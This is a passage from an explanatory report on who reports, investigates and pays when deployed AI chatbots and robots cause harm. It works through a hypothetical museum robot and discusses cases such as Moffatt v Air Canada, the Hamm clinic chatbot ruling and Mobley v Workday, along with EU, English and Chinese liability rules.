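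The paper also asks whether the same failure in many places is one incident or many. The developer benefits from treating it as both, because it needs to recognise a single fault and count how often it occurs. To calculate a rate, it also has to know how many sessions the venues ran without a problem. Ten reports from a venue with 50,000 sessions are less worrying than three from a venue with 500. The museum should therefore send its monthly session count even when it has nothing else to report.

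Sidhu and colleagues propose that a first report ask only for what the reporter can reasonably provide, and that the reporter mark each fact as known, estimated or unknown. Nobody has yet tested these proposals in practice, but they would suit a museum. Its attendant could write that the arm touched a boy's shoulder at 11.40 (known), that he was about half a metre away (estimated) and that she could not tell whether the robot had detected him (unknown). If the form required her to explain the cause, she would either guess or give up.

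### A developer's duty to find out

The corrosion in the Fire Ball suggests that manufacturers should sometimes look for harm instead of waiting to hear about it. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues philosophically for such a duty. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who exercises judgment over another person's important interests and must therefore put that person first. Lange argues that the developer of an AI assistant becomes a fiduciary when it designs the assistant to invite people's reliance over weeks or months and keeps control of the assistant's behaviour.

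A fiduciary's duty of care includes acquiring the knowledge that good judgment requires. Some harms build up too slowly for a user reading one conversation at a time to notice, but they are visible in the developer's data on many users. In Lange's view, a developer fails in its duty if it could detect such a pattern but does not, even if it could not have prevented the harm. If the developer says that monitoring would cost too much, independent reviewers should be able to check its figures and publish their findings.

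This argument does not transfer directly to the museum, because Lange limits the theory to extended relationships. A visitor who asks a robot about dinosaurs for two minutes has not come to rely on it as someone who confides in a companion chatbot every night has. A developer could fairly say that it has no fiduciary duty to someone who encounters its robot once.

But the developer can see patterns that others cannot, even without a long relationship. In the example of the fifty venues, no visitor or single museum can recognise a fault that occurs once in 20,000 sessions, while the developer can do so with little effort by asking all fifty. That is a good reason to expect the developer to ask, as a matter of ordinary reasonable care. Part 803 already requires device manufacturers to investigate and seek missing information, and Article 72 requires active monitoring of high-risk AI, so this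 expectation is less radical than its philosophical basis might suggest.

Lange acknowledges that a duty to know also gives the developer power over users, because the developer has to observe them more closely. A robot maker that kept video of every visitor to study its arm would learn how the arm behaves, but it would also put those visitors under surveillance. It could instead learn most of what it needs from the robot's records of speed, reach and emergency stops, and by asking each venue every month whether the arm had touched anyone or come close.

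## Liability: who pays when a deployed system causes harm

If the robot breaks a child's jaw despite the barrier and the attendant, the museum may have to compensate the family because it was careless, for instance in where it put the barrier. It may instead have to pay because the law treats what the system did or said as the museum's own act, which lawyers call attribution.

The difference between attribution and carelessness matters most when a deployer has been careful. Suppose a museum's staff asked its chatbot 300 questions before launch, and it later told a visitor about a lift that does not exist. The museum has a good defence against a claim of carelessness. Attributing the chatbot's words to the museum removes a different defence, that the words were not its own. The effect depends on the area of law. A ban on misleading advertising usually covers a false statement however carefully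 the business prepared it, so attribution nearly decides the case. In negligence, the visitor must still prove a lack of care.

A court can make an employer pay for an employee's carelessness, but it cannot sensibly ask whether a chatbot was careless. Ayres and Balkin (2024), law professors at Yale, point out that current AI systems do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention might let the people who use them escape liability. They hold the people who design, deploy and use AI responsible. Just as an employer can be liable for training or supervising staff badly, they argue, people can be liable for carelessly using an AI program that nobody has properly trained and regulated.

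Negligence law compensates an injured person only if someone was careless. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate what an autonomous system will do, and that some harm is inevitable. If both took reasonable care, the injured person gets no compensation under negligence law.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt read in a reply from Air Canada's chatbot that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement fare within 90 days. He applied after flying between Vancouver and Toronto, but Air Canada refused because another page of its website ruled out applications after travel.

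The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but denied liability for them. The tribunal called the airline's apparent suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission", and held that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. Moffatt had claimed 880.36 Canadian dollars. The tribunal awarded him 650.88 in damages, according to Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*.

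The tribunal attributed the chatbot's statement to Air Canada and applied negligence law to decide whether the airline had to pay for it. Its reasoning on negligence was thin. The lawyer Barry Sookman observes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the airline gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. Air Canada could have tried to show that it had tested the chatbot carefully and that the answer, though wrong, was not negligent. It also apparently did not rely on any disclaimer in its terms. *Moffatt* therefore does not establish that a deployer must pay for every wrong answer, and as a small-claims decision it does not bind other courts.

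The Air Canada chatbot case may not have involved AI. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, Air Canada had not used AI to develop the chatbot. If so, the tribunal was applying long-established law on programmed computers. But customers cannot tell from a chat window what kind of software is behind it, and the tribunal's reasoning about trusting the website applies equally whether or not the chatbot uses AI.

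### Google in Munich and a clinic in Hamm

A Munich court has considered a case about Google's "AI Overviews", the summaries that Google's AI writes above search results. In January 2026, people searched Google for a German publisher's name together with the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview they saw said the publisher was known for dubious practices and described subscription traps and unjustified bills. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies, although none of the linked pages connected them.

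On 28 May 2026, the court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the AI had evaluated the sources, arranged them in its own structure and added claims that none of them made (LG München I, 2026). Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court rejected Google's arguments that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. It also noted that the publisher could not sue the linked websites over a claim they had never made, so exempting Google from liability would have left a gap in the publisher's protection.

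The court issued an interim injunction, which is a temporary order to stop, and awarded no damages. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless. A Google spokesperson told Xpert.Digital (2026) that the company intended to appeal.

Google was both the developer and the deployer, so the judges did not have to choose which of the two should be liable. Their reasoning about control over the algorithms would be hard to apply to a museum that rents a chatbot, because the museum cannot change the chatbot's algorithms.

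The Higher Regional Court of Hamm had faced that problem two weeks earlier. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot answered patients' questions and offered them appointments. When asked whether the clinic's two managing directors, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered yes. Both were doctors, but neither had a specialist qualification, and two of the titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued under unfair competition law. The clinic replied that an outside firm had built and trained the chatbot, using only the clinic's accurate web pages.

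The court held that the answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. The clinic ran the chatbot and had enough control over it. It had shown this control after the complaint, when it had the contractor add an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false answers. It did not need to understand how the chatbot produced each answer. The judges added that the clinic would have lost even if liability had required carelessness, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications, a made-up answer was foreseeable, and preventing it was easy. The clinic was also responsible for its contractor's failure to think of this.

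On this reasoning, a museum controls its rented chatbot if it can get wrong answers about the lifts corrected. The Hamm court left open whether a deployer is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question. A user who coaxes the chatbot into insulting the museum's director might therefore have a weaker complaint than a visitor who asks about the lift and gets a wrong answer.

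The clinic must stop making the claims and pay €260 towards the association's costs, and it faces fines of up to €250,000 for each future breach. The ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and Hamm decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg and concludes that companies are now responsible for whatever their public-facing AI systems say. That conclusion is too broad, because the decisions rest on different statutes and higher courts may still reverse them. The Munich and Hamm courts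 only ordered companies to stop making certain statements, which is much milder than ordering them to pay damages for an injury such as a broken jaw. When a robot injures someone, the main question is still whether anyone was careless.

### Is an AI system its deployer's agent?

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI and Liability*, would apply attribution much more widely. They argue that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it as one. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their inaccuracies, and a company whose human agent signs a contract is bound by it. If using AI removed that responsibility, companies would have a reason to replace their writers, lawyers and doctors with software.

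The argument about incentives is convincing, but agency is a poor legal fit for a chatbot. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the subject, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can be sued in its own right. A chatbot cannot agree to anything, owe loyalty or pay damages. The *Restatement* says that a computer program cannot be an agent and is instead an "instrumentality" of the person who uses it.

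This objection doesn't help deployers much, because the law already makes people responsible for their tools. Sookman cites a 1972 American case in which a court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed. Treating AI as a tool can even be stricter than treating it as an agent, because an employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was acting on their own business, and a museum could hardly make that argument about its robot.

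Schneier and Sanders also leave open what "deploys" means. They ask whether Visa will take responsibility if an AI shopping agent makes a purchase its user does not want. The flyingpenguin blog post *Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?* objects that such an agent acts for the customer, whereas Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline. It would hold Visa liable for malfunctions and the customer liable for authorised purchases they regret. That seems right. If a visitor's own AI assistant orders ten museum tickets instead of two, the museum did not deploy the assistant and should not be liable for the mistake.

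The same post objects that "liable for inaccuracies" is a stricter standard than doctors or lawyers face. A doctor who gives wrong advice is liable for malpractice only if the advice fell below a professional standard. The comparison with human staff therefore supports making deployers responsible for their systems, but not making them pay for every error.

### Mobley v Workday: the vendor as agent

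Agency law applies more naturally when the supposed agent is a company. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, and other applicants later joined him. They allege that Workday's AI tools disproportionately reject people because of race, age or disability.

A federal court in California found it plausible that Workday was the agent of the employers it served, since they had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The court rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. In June 2026 it also let claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly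 Wire* reports that Workday had argued it could not be liable where its customers would not be, and that the court replied that an agent doing an employer's work can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminates. In July 2026 Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on the federal age claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. The court has let the age claims proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over forty can join. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* notes that this approval is preliminary and that Workday can contest it once the parties have exchanged evidence.

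The decision adds a party that may have to pay, but the employers could still face claims too. It concerns discrimination statutes that have their own rules about agents, so it would not apply directly to a child hurt by a robot. A similar idea might apply to a rental firm if its staff do part of the museum's job, such as deciding which children may approach the robot, rather than only delivering it.

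### Product liability: claims against the developer

A child's family may prefer to sue the robot's maker, especially if the museum did everything it reasonably could. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies, through national laws, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers a robot sold in summer 2026.

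Under the new directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for injuries caused by a defective product, whether or not it was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Software counts as a product, including AI that runs on somebody else's servers, so the family could sue the robot maker and perhaps also the model supplier, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer. The rental firm could also be liable, as a distributor, if nobody in the EU is liable and the firm fails to name its own supplier within a month.

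The family must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume that the robot was defective if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the family shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The maker remains responsible for faults caused by updates it controls. Even if the museum's barrier was too low, the maker owes the child the same amount, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the museum afterwards.

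The directive is harder to apply to chatbots. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not pure economic loss, so it would not cover Moffatt's wasted fare. It is unclear whether it covers an injury caused by a chatbot's wrong answer, because it does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that directs a wheelchair user to a steep ramp also gives bad information, but it does so because of how its software works. Courts will have to decide whether to treat such a chatbot like the newspaper or like defective software.

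A deployer can become a product's manufacturer by developing the product, having somebody else design or make it, or putting its own name or trademark on it. Using the product is not enough. In a 2022 case about a coffee machine that caught fire, the Court of Justice held that Philips could be liable because the machine carried its trademark, even though another company had made it. A museum that puts its logo on a robot it bought could likewise be liable as the robot's manufacturer.

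A deployer also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, the directive uses that threshold. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee, and also increases or changes the danger. A museum that fixed a long wooden pointer to the robot's hand could be liable for injuries the pointer caused, even if the museum was not at fault.

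The directive does not govern claims that a deployer was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so these claims still depend on national law. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability without fault for defective products. The Act covers robots, but probably not software supplied on its own.

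American product liability is mostly state law and is often less strict than its reputation suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that since 1998 the American Law Institute's guidance has judged design defects by weighing risks against usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to liability without fault. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make AI systems products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill has not become law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

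### Dividing £1 million

Suppose an English court awards the injured child £1 million and finds three parties at fault. The maker designed an arm that could swing too far, the rental firm set the robot up badly, and the museum never asked for a safety assessment that covered the ramp. The court puts 60% of the responsibility on the maker, a figure assumed for this example. It splits the rest between the museum and the rental firm 45 to 55, as the High Court did between the two organisers of Dreamspace V.

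The maker therefore bears £600,000, which leaves £400,000. The museum pays 45% of that, or £180,000, and the rental firm pays 55%, or £220,000.

In English law, each party whose fault caused the same injury is normally liable to the claimant for the whole sum. The child's family can therefore take the full £1 million from the museum, which can then recover the other two parties' shares under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 if they have the money to pay.

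| Who can pay | Maker | Museum | Rental firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | £600,000 | £180,000 | £220,000 |
| Museum and rental firm | £0 | £450,000 | £550,000 |
| Museum only | £0 | £1,000,000 | £0 |

The museum's share of the blame is the same in every row. If the maker is insolvent, the museum's bill rises by a factor of 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4), because the solvent parties bear only 40% of the responsibility. The factor grows with the maker's share. If the court had put 90% of the responsibility on the maker, the museum would normally pay only £45,000, but the maker's insolvency would raise that tenfold to £450,000. A museum that is only slightly at fault is therefore especially exposed to the risk of its supplier's insolvency.

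This is hard on the museum, but somebody has to bear the loss. Many American states have limited joint liability, so that some or all defendants pay only their own shares. If the maker were insolvent, a child under such a rule might collect £400,000 of the £1 million. The English rule seems fairer in this case because the museum, unlike the child, chose the supplier.

### China's order of payment

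Under Article 1198 of China's Civil Code, when a third party injures someone in a public place, the third party pays first. The venue's operator pays only if it failed in its own duty to keep people safe, and then only a "corresponding supplementary" amount, which it can recover from the third party.

Luo Sikai, a lawyer interviewed by Yicai, applied this to the case of a girl kicked by a robot at the Xiangyang science museum. The company running the show would be directly liable for its employee's mistake, and the museum would have supplementary liability. The robot's brand would pay nothing unless somebody proved the robot was defective.

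Suppose a Chinese court awarded the equivalent of £1 million and set the museum's supplementary liability at 30%. If the operating company could pay, the museum would ultimately pay nothing. If the company had no money, the museum would pay £300,000, its right to recover that sum would be worthless, and the child would not receive the remaining £700,000. The Chinese rule protects venues better than the English rule does, but it can leave the injured person with less compensation.

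Luo also points to a practical problem with any system that divides liability into shares. Traffic police in China issue a report assigning responsibility after a road accident, but there is often no trusted third party to do this after a robot accident, so the family has to go to court.

### Indemnities and caps

Contracts can shift these losses between the parties. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a cap limits how much one party can recover from another. Neither normally affects the child, who did not sign the contract.

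An indemnity in a hire contract can make the customer pay for harm caused by the supplier's operator. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire) Ltd* (1987), a firm hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man at a quarry. The man's widow recovered damages from the hire firm. The hire contract made the customer responsible for the driver's negligence, so the Court of Appeal let the hire firm recover the money from the customer. A museum that hires a robot with an operator could sign a similar clause without noticing.

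The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 forbids a business from excluding or limiting its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The ban did not help the customer in *Thompson*, because the widow had received her compensation and the clause only determined which business would pay it. The 1978 Act likewise lets parties agree to limit contribution between themselves.

Suppose the museum's hire contract caps the rental firm's total liability to it, including contribution, at £10,000. The child's family collects the full £1 million from the museum. The museum recovers £600,000 from the maker but only £10,000 of the rental firm's £220,000 share, so it pays £390,000 instead of £180,000. If the maker is insolvent and pays nothing, the museum pays £990,000. A court might refuse to enforce the cap if it was an unreasonable standard term, but the museum should ask for an exception for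 injuries before it signs.

Model suppliers' indemnities mostly cover risks other than injury. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, and limited most other liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous year. If a chatbot company had paid its supplier £20,000 in that year, a cap of about that amount would be of little use against a serious injury claim. A museum using the company's chatbot would probably have no contract with the model supplier.

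### Insurers' AI exclusions

A museum's public liability insurance is becoming less certain to cover harm caused by the museum's AI systems. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy.

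If the museum's policy had an exclusion like Verisk's, the insurer could argue that the broken jaw arose out of generative AI, because a language model's livelier answers made the arm gesture more widely. The museum would reply that a motor and a metal arm caused the injury. To avoid having this dispute after an accident, a museum should tell its insurer about the robot beforehand, including the language model, and get written confirmation that injuries to visitors are covered.

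Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The policy might cover losses from a chatbot whose accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%. To make a claim, a museum would need a record of how well its chatbot performed at the start, which is another reason to keep its acceptance test results.

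Robot insurance is at a similarly early stage in China. An insurance employee told Yicai that her company covers injuries to third parties but negotiates most policies individually, because it has no settled standards. Luo adds that insurers have almost no past claims to base premiums on, that each generation of robots differs from the last, and that makers may not want to share their data.

### Should whoever can prevent harm most cheaply pay?

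Many economists and lawyers would instead start by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that it should bear the cost of accidents. It then has a reason to take precautions, which reduces society's total spending on accidents and their prevention.

Liability is easy to assign when one party is clearly better placed to fix the failure. If a museum's chatbot gives wrong information about the lift, an employee can correct it in ten minutes, while the model supplier knows nothing about the building. If the chatbot tells children how to light matches, the supplier can fix the fault once for every customer.

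The robot's arm is a harder case. Suppose the maker could fit every robot with a better force limiter for £200,000 in total, or each venue could build a solid barrier for £2,000. Barriers for 50 venues would cost £100,000, so the venues would be the cheapest avoiders. Barriers for 500 venues would cost £1 million, so the cheapest avoider would be the maker. A rule that made only the cheapest avoider pay would require a judge in one child's case to know how many robots the maker had sold, and the answer could change the following year.

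It may also be worth taking both precautions, because the barrier protects children from undiscovered faults and the limiter protects an attendant who has to step inside the barrier. If the law made only one party pay, the other would have little reason to spend anything. Negligence with apportionment works better, because each party risks having to pay if it skips a precaution that was worth its cost. Product liability gives the maker a further reason to look for dangers that nobody else can see.

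Calabresi's idea works better for dividing tasks, or for deciding whose failure was worse when several parties have failed, than for choosing a single payer. The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply may not know about the danger unless someone tells it, and it may have no money. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that liability gives parties too little incentive to prevent harm they could not pay for. A start-up with £50,000 in the bank stands to lose the same £50,000 whether its robot causes a £100,000 injury or a £10 million one.

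Lawsuits also do little about harms too small to sue over. Schneier and Sanders hope that liability will push Google to make errors in its AI Overviews very rare. flyingpenguin replies that hardly anybody sues successfully over a wrong restaurant summary, and that a company facing unlimited claims might withdraw the feature. The Hamm case suggests a partial answer to flyingpenguin's first objection, since a consumer association brought it and no patient had to prove a loss.

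### Will small deployers carry developers' risks?

A small museum has good reason to worry because it is the easiest party to find and sue, and it probably has insurance and a building that could pay for a claim. The system's maker may be abroad or insolvent, the contract may cap what the museum can recover, and the museum's insurance policy may exclude AI. In the example above, the museum's share of the blame was £180,000, but these factors left it with a bill of £990,000.

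Museums have more reason to worry about having to pay than about being blamed. A museum that chose its supplier carefully and followed good advice will usually not be liable in English negligence law, so another party's insolvency would not increase what it owes. The new EU directive also gives families a better reason to sue the maker first. The museums most at risk are those that made a modest mistake and hired from a firm with no money.

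Compulsory insurance for makers and rental firms would be better than exempting small deployers from liability. An exemption would be a poor solution because it would move the loss to the injured child, who is even less able to bear it, and because a small museum's robot can injure someone as badly as a large museum's. With insurance, the child would have a fund to claim against, and insurers would have a reason to charge more for robots with bad records. Insurers may not yet have the data to set those prices well, so a law might have to begin with a moderate minimum sum and raise it later. Legislators could also stop suppliers from using standard terms to cap contribution for personal injuries.

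Until then, before it signs, a museum can ask the rental firm for an insurance certificate that covers this robot in public use, and check that it is current. English law probably does not require that check, but the insurance matters anyway. The museum can also refuse terms that make it indemnify the operator's mistakes or that cap contribution for injuries. If the rental firm has no insurance and the museum's own insurer will not cover the robot, the museum should not put it in front of the public.
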